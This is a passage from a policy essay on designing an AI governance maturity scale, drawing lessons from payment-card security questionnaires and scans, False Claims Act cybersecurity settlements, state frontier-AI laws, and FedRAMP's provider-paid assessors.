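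CMMC's rule for conditional status combines gates and points, but CMMC gives buyers less detail than this. When the government assesses a contractor under the 2020 method, the database shows a total, such as 105 out of 110, and the date by which the contractor expects to reach 110, but not the result for each requirement. A purchasing officer who sees 105 cannot tell whether the contractor has one serious gap or five minor ones.

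Security is a good reason to publish less detail. If a public profile puts a developer at level 1 for protection against theft, thieves can see where to try. The Defense Department limits access to its contractors' scores. An AI scheme could do something similar by publishing only the overall level and showing the full profile to regulators and to buyers who agree to keep it confidential. This would make it harder for outside researchers to notice a suspicious score, so the scheme could release the full profile once the developer has had time to fix the weak area.

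Sales teams will also be tempted to turn the profile back into an average. The developer could advertise "an average governance score of 4.2", which is true but leaves out what the buyer needs to know. The scheme's terms of use should require anyone who quotes the area scores to also quote the level.

Provisional status fits into the same format if the scheme shows it separately. A developer could appear as "level 2, provisionally level 3 until June 1", with the number of open gaps. Criteria that act as gates, such as completing the required dangerous-capability tests, should never be eligible for provisional status, because a developer could release a model and cause harm before the deadline. Even for minor gaps, 180 days is a long time for a company that releases a model every few months. A better deadline would be the next major release or 90 days, whichever comes first. A developer with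 any gaps still open at that point would automatically return to level 2.

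## Self-completed questionnaires and outside scans in payment security

Gates, points and deadlines all depend on the answers people give, and no scoring rule can correct a false one. The payment card industry checks some of the answers cheaply. Most businesses that accept cards assess themselves by questionnaire, and an outside firm scans their websites over the internet for security flaws.

### How the card brands enforce their standard

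The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) dates from 2004 and has 12 broad requirements, on matters such as firewalls, encryption, access to data and security testing. The version that applied until March 2024 broke these down into 417 test procedures, according to the *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also assesses businesses against the standard. A company that fails a single control does not comply, as Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) explains.

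Visa, MasterCard and three other card brands formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard and approves the firms that check compliance. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, explain that the pressure to comply comes through the banks. A merchant needs an account with a bank that handles its card payments, and that bank asks the merchant for proof of compliance. The card brands ask the bank for the same proof. The council does not penalize anyone itself, and its *If my business was deemed compliant but my system was still breached* (2012) refers businesses to the card brands for any consequences of a breach.

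Scrutiny of a merchant depends mainly on how many card transactions it handles. The thresholds vary between banks and card brands, but merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year generally need an on-site audit by an approved assessor, and those with 1 million to 6 million may need one too. Merchants below that, including most online merchants, need only a completed questionnaire and passing quarterly remote scans.

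A company officer signs an attestation that accompanies the questionnaire, stating that the answers fairly represent the results of the assessment and acknowledging that the company must stay compliant at all times. The bank therefore knows who vouched for the answers, but it usually receives no evidence supporting them.

The scan can confirm only a small part of what that person signs. Rahaman and colleagues examined the most comprehensive questionnaire for merchants, which has 340 questions. They classed 271 as questions about company policies or the capabilities of the merchant's software, which an outsider can't check automatically. The other 69 concern the security of networks, systems and applications, and a scan can check 31 of them. The bank has to take the merchant's word on the remaining 309 questions, or 91% of the total.

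A scan can detect, for example, that a shop's database accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, that its security certificate has expired, or that its server runs outdated software. It cannot show whether the shop stores customers' three-digit card security codes, which the standard forbids, or who has a key to the server room.

### A test shop with 35 planted flaws

To test how well the scans detect flaws that are visible from outside, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop from software that real merchants use. It had working customer accounts, a shopping cart and a checkout, with a dummy system in place of real card payments. They planted 35 flaws in it. Six concerned how the shop stored passwords and card data, which no remote scan can check. The other 29 were within the scope of the scans, and the rules required merchants to fix 26 of those before getting a certificate.

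The researchers then signed up with six commercial scanning services as ordinary customers. The council had approved four of the services, and the other two sold scans for the same purpose without its approval. Two of the approved services offered free trials with the same features as the paid version, so scanning fees totaled only $1,198. Each service first scanned the shop with all the flaws in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service told them to fix and repeated the scan until they had a certificate.

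| Scanning service | Advertised price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (approved) | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| B (approved) | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| C (approved) | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| D (approved, uses C's scanning system) | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| E (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| F (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

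All six services certified a shop with serious flaws. Even service A, by far the strictest, passed a shop that sent sensitive information without encryption, allowed unlimited password guesses, and had login forms that let an attacker send commands to the database. The rules required merchants to fix all seven flaws that remained when service A certified the shop.

Rahaman and colleagues' abstract says that none of the six services fully complied with the council's scanning guidelines, but their results section and conclusion say that five did not. The results section counts only services that detected a flaw that should have meant automatic failure and issued a certificate anyway. Service A, the sixth, made the researchers fix the flaws it found but missed others that scanners should look for under the guidelines, which may be why the abstract includes it. Five is the better-supported number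 for services that issued certificates despite the flaws they detected.

Missed flaws and ignored flaws need different remedies. Some flaws are hard to find from outside. Each service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many of them probing its forms for weaknesses, so the misses were not due to a lack of effort. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better on the flaws that the payment scanners had missed, and only one of the four found either of the login forms that exposed the database. Stricter services would not have helped much here, although better tools might have.

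But all six services detected that the database was open to the internet, which the guidelines treat as an automatic failure. Only A and B required a fix. The other four listed it as minor or informational and certified the shop. Better scanning technology would not change that result, because the scans had already found the problem.

The strictest service also mistook a currency-switching feature for a security flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to get their certificate. A merchant in that position might reasonably conclude that the service was incompetent and look for another one.

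Six services are too few to show whether approved scanners are better than unapproved ones, or whether price is related to quality. Services C and D sold essentially the same scan, but one charged six times as much as the other. The study did not test on-site audits, which most merchants don't need and which the researchers could not have tested without an audit firm's cooperation. No one seems to have repeated the planted-flaw test since, so the scanners may now be better or worse than they were in 2019.

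### The same flaws in real shops

If scanners pass websites that have security flaws, such websites should be common. In May 2019 Rahaman and colleagues checked 1,203 websites that took card payments. They could not attack real businesses as they had attacked their own test site, so they wrote a less intrusive tool that ran 17 of the 29 checks with very few requests. All but 68 of the sites (94%) had at least one violation, and 86% had at least one that should have made the site non-compliant.

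Most of the 86% comes from one kind of flaw. About three-quarters of the sites that should have failed, 760 in all, loaded code from another company without checking that nobody had altered it. Flaws that an attacker could use more directly were less common. About 14% of sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, 9% ran a vulnerable version of a remote login program, and 5% had a database open to the internet. The tool found no site with a default database password.

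The code check still matters. Verizon's 2024 report describes a 2018 breach in which attackers used altered code from an outside supplier to copy airline customers' details as they paid, affecting 380,000 transactions. The account comes from a contributor whose company sells protection against such attacks, but the standard now requires merchants to list and authorize the outside code on their payment pages.

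Less visited sites did worse. Of 105 sites near the bottom of a list of the million most popular, 27 had a database open to the internet, compared with none of 288 near the top. Small sites like these are also the most likely to rely on only a questionnaire and a scan.

Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because their banks should have demanded it, but some may never have been scanned. In Verizon's data for 2023, 20% of the organizations that had hired an assessor could not show four external scans in the previous year. The results from the live sites therefore measure the whole system, including banks that do not read the reports they collect, and the test shop is better evidence about the scanners themselves.

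### Why merchants look for a lenient scanner

Rahaman and colleagues had to make 21 fixes to satisfy service A and 10 to satisfy service D. The council had approved both services, so a bank would presumably have accepted either certificate. A merchant that chose D would have paid $1,695 less for the scan and made 11 fewer fixes. It would also have run a greater risk of a breach, but much of the damage from stolen cards falls on cardholders and the banks that issued the cards.

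Scanning firms noticed this early. Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, interviewed Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of an approved scanning company. He said some customers argued over the severity of flaws because they needed to pass. His company sent them to a competitor it expected to be more lenient, because it did not want to be responsible for a flaw it had missed. Rich Mogull, an independent consultant, described merchants who told scanners they would go elsewhere if the scan was too tough. Both men were giving opinions from within the trade, and Grossman was selling a more careful service. The test shop later showed that some scanners were lenient.

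Grossman also complained that a scanner faced no penalty for passing a merchant that later suffered a breach. The council could withdraw a scanner's approval, but its general manager at the time, Bob Russo, told Vaas that it did not "get involved in forensics" and left breaches to the card brands. The council therefore wasn't investigating whether a scanner's certificates had been sound.

The council had become more active by 2019, when it told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warned scanning companies or removed them from the approved list after their customers complained. Complaints should expose companies that are slow, rude or wrong about a flaw, but are unlikely to expose lenient ones, because a merchant that has passed easily has no reason to complain. A similar conflict arises when cloud providers pay for the assessments of services they sell to the US government.

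The council also tests scanners before it approves them, using websites with planted flaws much like the researchers' own. It keeps changing these websites so that scanners cannot learn which flaws to expect. But a scanner that knows it is being tested has every reason to report everything it finds. The researchers posed as a small shop, so they saw how each scanner treated a customer who wanted to pass.

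### Exceptions to an all-or-nothing standard

A merchant that has a legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written may use a compensating control, which is a different safeguard meant to do the same job. On the questionnaire, the merchant ticks "Yes with CCW", which counts as a pass, and attaches a worksheet describing the substitute.

Verizon reports that 25.4% of the organizations in its 2023 data used at least one compensating control. The share had varied between about 18% and 42% since 2015. Organizations used these controls most for the requirement on secure systems and software, which includes installing security updates promptly. An old payment terminal, for example, may have no update to install, so a company might isolate it from the rest of the network instead.

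A standard with 417 test procedures probably needs some such provision, but Mogull called compensating controls a "real gray area" in 2007. Under Australia's Essential Eight, an assessor decides whether a substitute control is adequate. A merchant that completes its own payment security questionnaire is the first to judge its own substitute, and a remote scan often cannot detect that substitute.

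Verizon's figures come from assessors' reports, so they don't show how often merchants who assess themselves use this option, or how well they justify it. The standard also became more flexible with version 4.0, released in 2022, which lets organizations design their own controls for many requirements if the controls meet the stated objective. This may improve security at companies with good engineers and a competent assessor, but it makes the assessment depend even more on the assessor's judgment.

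A scheme that allows substitutes could limit the damage by requiring someone outside the company to approve each one, with an expiry date, and by publishing how many each certificate depends on. A bank or buyer should be able to tell a certificate with no substitutes from one with nine, because they are different evidence.

### Compliance before a breach and after it

The best-known argument for the standard comes from Verizon, which both investigates card breaches and assesses companies. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) states that none of the nearly 300 breaches the company investigated between 2010 and 2016 occurred at an organization that was fully compliant at the time. Verizon's 2018 report repeats the finding. eWEEK (2018) reports the company's broadest version of the claim, that no fully compliant organization had suffered a confirmed breach in 14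 years.

Chance cannot explain why none of the 300 breached organizations was compliant. The share of companies that fully complied when Verizon checked them partway through the year rose almost fivefold between 2011 and 2016, to 55.4%, which implies about 11% in 2011. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, and investigators measured it in the same way, about 33 of the 300 should have been compliant even at the 2011 rate.

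One explanation is that compliance protects companies very well. It probably gives them some protection, since attackers do use the weaknesses that the standard tells companies to remove. The other explanation is that investigators judge compliance in hindsight. According to Verizon's 2018 report, they establish whether a breach occurred, whether there were significant compliance failures, and which of these contributed to the breach. An investigator who already knows that a thief got in has a good idea where to look and needs only one failed control to find the company noncompliant, and a breach nearly always involves one. If every breach leads to a finding of noncompliance, Verizon would have found no compliant companies among those breached, however little the standard helped.

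The companies in the midyear checks had also hired an assessor and were preparing for their annual assessment, whereas a breached company could be a small shop that had never taken the standard seriously. In 2010 Verizon made a more modest claim, that breached organizations were 50% less likely to be compliant than its assessment customers. If that referred to full compliance, some breached organizations must have complied, which would contradict the later claim, but it may have referred to individual requirements.

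The difference between breached and other companies looks smaller when requirements are compared one at a time. According to the 2018 report, between 60% and 92% of breached organizations, depending on the year, had not properly tested their defenses. In the 2023 midyear checks, 52% of organizations fell short on the same requirement. The comparison is rough because the years and companies differ, but weak testing was evidently also common among companies that had not been breached.

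The US retailer Target is a useful test of the two explanations because someone had assessed it before its breach. In 2013 thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the company. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the theft to insecure practices in Target's internal networks, and note that it had compliant status. A retailer of that size was far above the threshold for an on-site audit, so self-completed questionnaires can't be blamed for this case.

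Three explanations could reconcile Target's status with Verizon's finding. The assessor may have missed something, the controls may have lapsed after the assessment, or the thieves may have used systems the assessment did not cover. The council's chief technology officer, Troy Leach, gave the last two explanations when Goodspeed (2017), in *Council CTO on Verizon’s Payment Security Report*, asked him about Verizon's claim. He said that compliance confirms that defenses exist "for that moment in time", and that some breaches begin in systems nobody evaluated, such as a wireless network that an assessment had wrongly left out.

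Lapses are common. Verizon (2015) found that only 29% of companies still fully complied less than a year after passing an assessment. In 2023, only 14.3% fully complied at a midyear check, although nearly all had passed an earlier assessment. The 2023 percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 63 organizations, nine of them compliant, and many were switching to the new version of the standard. The companies failed only 4.5% of the controls on average, so most were close to compliance. Under an all-or-nothing rule, however, an investigator could have declared six in seven of the companies noncompliant on the day of a breach.

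The council has sometimes gone further than Leach did. A breach at CardSystems, a payment processor, exposed data on 40 million cardholders. The company said that an independent assessor had audited it in December 2003 and that Visa had given it a seal of approval the following June. But it had been storing data from the cards' magnetic stripes, which the standard prohibits. A council spokesperson told Vaas that CardSystems was therefore not compliant, and that no compliant organization had ever suffered a breach.

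That may be true by the council's definition, but it is little help to anyone deciding whether to trust a company before a breach. A bank or customer can see only the certificate, so they need to know how often companies with a valid certificate are breached, compared with similar companies without one. Verizon's zero does not answer this because it leaves out whether each breached company held a certificate at the time. The card brands could publish these breach rates, along with the name of the firm that issued each certificate.

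The same problem will arise for an AI governance scale after its first serious incident. The scale's operator will be tempted to say that the developer cannot have been at level 3, and an investigator will almost certainly find an unmet criterion to support this. The operator should record the developer's published level as of the day before the incident and count the incident against that level. Investigators can still work out whether the assessor, a lapse by the developer or the scope of the assessment was to blame.

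### Pairing a questionnaire with an outside test

The payment industry's combination of questionnaire and scan is worth copying in part. Suppose an AI developer states on a questionnaire that its public model refuses to help make a nerve agent, and that it tested the model before its staff began using it. An outside firm can easily check the refusals by sending the model a few hundred requests. But the firm cannot tell from the public model when the developer ran its internal tests, just as a scan cannot show how a shop stores card numbers. The outside test therefore makes a false answer about refusals risky but has almost no effect on the answer about timing.

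A scheme should therefore mark which answers an outside test can confirm and display the rest as the developer's own claims. It should also compare the confirmable answers with the test results automatically. Rahaman and colleagues doubt that banks and card brands can screen millions of questionnaires and scan reports by hand, but a computer could easily compare a scan's results with the answers to the 31 questions it can check. A merchant that gets several of those wrong has probably made mistakes in the other 309 too, so its questionnaire is a good one to audit.

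Testing firms also need to be tested by someone posing as an ordinary client. The operator of an AI assessment scheme could set up a small company, train a model to comply with certain forbidden requests (with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones), and hire each approved firm in turn. It should distinguish failures that a firm detects but excuses from those it misses, since only the missed ones call for better tools. The planted failures would have to change each time, and the results should affect the firm's approval, as with the back-checks used in some other industries.

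The results should also be public. Some scanning services' terms forbade customers to publish comparisons of the services' performance, so Rahaman and colleagues had to leave out the names. Merchants therefore could not use the study to find a strict scanner, and banks could not use it to decide which lenient scanners' certificates to stop accepting. A scheme can prevent this by refusing to approve any tester whose contracts contain such a term.

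## Penalties for false statements and protection for insiders

A merchant that signs a false payment security questionnaire answers mainly to its bank, but a defense contractor that gives the US government a false cybersecurity score may have to pay three times what the government lost under the False Claims Act. The act also lets an employee who exposes the false score collect part of the money. It dates from the Civil War and was aimed at dishonest suppliers. In October 2021, the Justice Department announced an initiative to use it against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

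### From a signed score to a false claim

The contractor enters its score in a government database, wins a contract that requires the security measures, and later sends invoices. Under the U.S. Code's *False claims*, a company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly uses a false statement that is material to one. A statement is material if it could naturally influence whether the government pays. Although the score is not itself a request for money, a false score can therefore make ordinary invoices fraudulent, even if the contractor did the rest of the work well.

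Under the act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the government does not have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it. Suppose a director signs a statement that the company meets all 110 requirements. A director who has read a test report that shows otherwise has actual knowledge. Telling the security staff to keep such reports to themselves would be deliberate ignorance, and signing without asking anyone would probably be reckless disregard. The act does not punish honest mistakes, such as misreading an ambiguous requirement after checking the records.

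An attestation makes knowledge easier to prove, because investigators can ask what the person who signed it had seen. The signer may also be personally at risk, since the act applies to any person who causes a false claim. An early draft of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, went further. It would have required a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). However, an officer who fears prosecution may collect signed assurances from subordinates, which are only as reliable as the evidence behind them.

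### Two scores that were wrong by more than 240 points

MORSECORP, a software developer with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

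The company's head of security, Kevin Berich, started the case by suing MORSECORP and its chief executive in January 2023 (Foley, 2025). MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million in March 2025, and Berich received $851,000. The company admitted the facts about its scores and also admitted using an outside email host for more than four years without ensuring that the host met the government's security requirements.

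The consultant's warning probably weakened the company's legal position the most. Before July 2022, MORSECORP might have argued that it had misunderstood the requirements, but after that it knew about the problem and left the old score in place. Crowell & Moring call this the first settlement under the act based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment.

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021 while working for the Navy. Government assessors examined its systems in February 2024 and gave it −170, according to Sidley (2026). No insider seems to have been involved. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 but did not admit liability, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* describes the claims as "allegations only".

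A disagreement about wording could hardly explain a gap of 280 points. LOGZONE must have failed at least 76 of the 110 requirements, even if its failures were concentrated in those worth the most points. The settlement does not establish whether the company lied or never seriously checked.

The government also reacted slowly. LOGZONE's disputed claims for payment continued until March 2025, 13 months after the assessment. If the case had gone to trial, the company could have argued that the score was not material because the Navy kept paying. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government keeps paying when it knows of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation is immaterial. A buyer that wants to enforce a required level should therefore respond as soon as it learns that a supplier falls short, at least by demanding a remediation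 plan.

### How much the penalties deter

The law sets damages at three times the government's loss, plus a fixed penalty for each false claim. Companies that settle usually pay less. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) explains that $253,572 of LOGZONE's payment was restitution, so the company paid twice that amount. It had received $682,193 under the contracts and kept about a quarter of it.

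Suppose that a false score brings a contractor G dollars, that the government counts the same amount as its loss, and that it recovers m times that amount if it catches the contractor. The contractor then ends up (m − 1)G worse off than if it had been honest. With that loss in the earlier inequality, overstating pays on average if

p < 1/m

where p is the chance of detection. Triple damages therefore deter a purely calculating contractor only if p is above 33%, and double damages only if it is above 50%. Legal fees, penalties for each claim and lost business lower these thresholds, perhaps by a lot for a company that depends on government work.

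The actual chance of a settlement is far lower. Mayer Brown counts nine cybersecurity settlements under the act in fiscal 2025, together worth more than $52 million. About 80,000 companies would have needed outside assessments under the suspended phase of CMMC. If one in ten of them had overstated its score, and all nine settlements came from that group, the government would have settled with about 1 in 900 of the overstating companies that year. Over six years at that pace, it would settle with fewer than 1 in 100.

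This somewhat understates the risk, because lawsuits can stay secret for years and some contractors correct their scores before anyone sues. The totals also more than tripled in each of the previous two years, but a few large settlements can raise the total without making detection more likely. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) identifies LOGZONE's settlement in June as the first publicly reported cybersecurity settlement of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

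Five recent cases show how the government finds out.

| Contractor | Settlement | How the case surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | $4.6 million | Lawsuit by its head of security |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, mid-2025 | $1.75 million | They reported themselves |
| LOGZONE, June 2026 | $507,144 | Government assessment |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | Whistleblower |
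| ILC, November 2026 | $13 million | Lawsuit by its former director of cybersecurity |

Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay over $2 million to settle False Claims Act allegations (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims*, 2026), in a case started by a whistleblower (Smoak, *Honeywell Aerospace to Pay Over $2M to Resolve Whistleblower-Initiated False Claims Act*, 2026). The ILC Dover settlement covered alleged failures between 2018 and 2024 (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, 2026). ILC Dover's parent company said it had inherited the problem when it bought the firm, and it settled without admitting liability.

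Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from posting scores. A company that never posts a score cannot be accused of posting a false one, and a third of the contractors in the 2026 survey had not submitted theirs. Those contractors give up contracts that require a score, but a company that stayed out of a voluntary scheme would not lose contracts that way. Other companies may ask their lawyers to commission the security review, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the findings out of court. That can be a sensible way to look for gaps, or a way to hide bad findings. A scheme could make findings harder to hide by requiring the signer to list every outside assessment from the past two years, with its result. MORSECORP would then have had to disclose the −142 score or lie about a document that its consultant could produce.

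### Why insiders matter so much

Under the U.S. Code, someone who knows about a false claim can sue in the government's name. The insider files the complaint under seal and gives the government the evidence. The government then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, and courts often extend that period. The insider receives 15% to 25% of any recovery if the government takes over, or 25% to 30% if it declines and the insider continues alone. Berich's share was 18.5%, and ILC's former director received $2.35 million, or about 18%.

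An employer that punishes someone for such a lawsuit must give them their job back, pay them double back pay and compensate them for other losses. These remedies are limited because the employee may have to go to court to get them and may not want to return to the job. A court can reduce the share of an insider who planned the fraud, and an insider convicted for taking part gets nothing.

Insiders can raise p at much lower cost than inspectors can. Suppose each person who knows about a false score has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 10% if two people know and 40% if ten know, which is above the threshold for triple damages. In practice colleagues influence each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But requiring several people to sign the underlying test records should make reporting a false score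 riskier, especially at a large company. Small companies, where perhaps only the owner and one technician know the truth, need more outside checks.

A percentage reward could tempt an insider to wait while the damages grow. The act limits this by barring anyone else from bringing a related lawsuit once the first person has filed, so an insider who waits may lose the whole reward to a colleague.

Courts may still end lawsuits by insiders. In September 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that these lawsuits violate the Constitution's rules on appointing officials. But it sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that similar challenges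 are pending in two other appeals courts. Without these lawsuits, the government would have to rely mainly on its own assessments and on companies that confess.

### Getting companies to correct themselves

In July 2022, MORSECORP could have corrected its score or kept quiet. A safe harbor is meant to make correction the better choice by reducing the penalty for a company that reports its own error. Under the False Claims Act, a court may reduce damages from triple to no less than double if the company tells the government everything it knows about the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully. The company must report before any legal action begins and before it knows of an investigation.

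That is a modest reward. LOGZONE paid double without, as far as the public record shows, having reported itself. More generally, suppose a company that confesses pays s times the government's loss and one that the government catches pays m times. Keeping quiet is cheaper on average if

p < s/m

With s = 2 and m = 3, a company that has just found its error saves money by keeping quiet unless the chance of detection is above 67%. If a company that confessed had to pay only the loss, the threshold would fall to 33%. Confessing also puts the contract at risk, which gives the company another reason to keep quiet.

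The Justice Department can be more generous in a settlement. Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and its private equity owner made several written disclosures, cooperated and fixed their problems promptly. The department publicly gave them credit for this, but they still paid $1.75 million. The department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* does not give the size of the discount, so another contractor can't easily estimate how much it would save by doing the same.

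Environmental regulation offers better evidence. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency may still collect what the company saved by not complying. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined facilities' disclosures under this program and found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Enforcement and leniency therefore seem to work better together than either does alone.

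The same researchers then examined what companies did after promising to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat or had a history of poor compliance. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less.

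Facilities chose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may reflect better management rather than the program. Pollution is also easier to measure than the quality of a safety test. Still, the results are a reason not to substitute a safe harbor for inspections, and not to trust the worst performers to reform themselves because they have signed a commitment.

A complete amnesty would also invite abuse. An AI developer could claim level 3 in January, win a contract, and confess in October when it hears that an audit is coming. It would keep nine months of income from a level it never reached. A scheme can prevent most of this by requiring the developer to report the error within 30 days of finding it and before anyone announces a check, lowering its level immediately, and making it give up whatever it gained. The developer should also get no leniency for a second error on the same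 criterion. The scheme should publish each correction, because otherwise a developer could advertise the high level widely and correct it without the public noticing.

### What a false safety statement costs an AI developer

California and New York have passed laws that forbid false statements about the most serious AI risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain nearly identical wording. Both laws apply to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue count as large and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

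Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

| | False Claims Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
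|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but careless statement | Covered only if reckless | Covered if unreasonable | Covered if unreasonable |
| Maximum cost | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | The Justice Department or an insider | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
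| Insiders | A share of the recovery and remedies for retaliation | Protection for some safety staff, no reward | No protection of its own |

On paper, the state laws are stricter about carelessness, since a sincere executive who had no reasonable basis for a safety claim could break them without being reckless. But a $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Suppose a false statement wins a $10 million contract, and a developer that is caught loses the contract and pays a $1 million fine. The developer would still profit on average from overstating unless the chance of detection is above 91%. A court might count repeated statements as separate violations, which would raise the total fine.

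Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines, from $10 million and $30 million. Both laws prohibit smaller frontier developers from misleading the public too, but they set fines only for large developers.

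Both laws also penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This makes the framework's commitments binding, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A violation is harder to detect if the developer promised to "assess models as appropriate" than if it promised a fixed list of tests before every release.

SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone in Berich's position would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who notices that the tests never ran might not. A late amendment removed contractors from this protection, according to the California Legislature, although outside testers may be among the first to see a false claim. From January 2027, the state attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees'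 reports, which should show whether anyone uses the system.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the whistleblower protection and outside audits that earlier drafts contained. Employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law, but it offers them no share of a fine.

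General laws against deceiving customers and investors also apply to AI companies. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patient records, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely the software made things up. That case concerned a specific error rate, which is much easier to challenge than a statement such as "we take safety seriously."

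The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one.

A federal agency that buys AI services does not need a new statute to increase the penalties for reporting a false maturity level. If it makes the level a condition of payment, a developer that knowingly misreports it risks triple damages, and the developer's own staff can sue. The agency would have to define the level precisely and act when it learns of a shortfall. A private buyer's contract could require a refund if the reported level proves false and forbid the developer from punishing employees who report the misstatement.

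## Assessors paid by the provider in US cloud authorization

The False Claims Act punishes suppliers after the government has relied on a false statement. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) tries to find problems earlier, before federal agencies trust a cloud service with their data. An accredited assessor tests the service's security, but the service's provider chooses and pays the assessor.

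The White House's Office of Management and Budget set up FedRAMP in 2011, and the General Services Administration runs it. Before FedRAMP, agencies vetted cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. Now they can share one review, an approach known as "do once, use many times", according to the Government Accountability Office's *Cloud Security* (2024). Sharing a review saves a lot of work, but any mistake in it carries over to every agency that relies on it.

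### From security plan to public listing

A provider with a federal agency as its sponsor goes through six steps:

1. The provider writes a security plan, which describes the service and explains how it meets each requirement. The requirements are stricter for services whose failure would do more damage.
2. The provider hires an accredited assessor, which tests the service and reports its findings.
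3. The sponsoring agency reviews the plan and the findings and decides whether to accept the risk. If it does, it can start using the service.
4. FedRAMP's own office reviews the whole package.
5. FedRAMP lists the service as authorized on its public website, the Marketplace. Services still under review also appear there, marked "in process".
6. The provider keeps reporting on the service's security, and an assessor tests part of it again each year. Over three years, these tests have to cover every requirement.

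Because agencies can use the service from step 3, FedRAMP's review may come long after they have moved their data.

FedRAMP accepts work only from assessors accredited by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules for assessors, the association checks each one every year and fully reassesses it every two years. An assessor can't examine a service within two years of advising on it, and one that loses FedRAMP's recognition twice can never get it back. These rules should keep out incompetent assessors and those who would be grading their own advice, but the provider still chooses among the rest. The rules may even add to the commercial pressure on assessors, who need clients because they must complete at least two assessments every two years to keep their recognition.

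GAO sent questionnaires about the authorization process to six agencies and 13 providers. Agencies reported that some providers did not fully understand the process and had incomplete documentation, while providers reported that assessors were inconsistent. This could mean that some assessors were too lenient, or that a provider disliked getting a strict assessor after a lenient one. All 13 providers had obtained an authorization, so GAO did not hear from any that had given up. An earlier GAO review found that agencies' own reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP authorized many of the resulting packages despite missing details.

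### The review of GCC High

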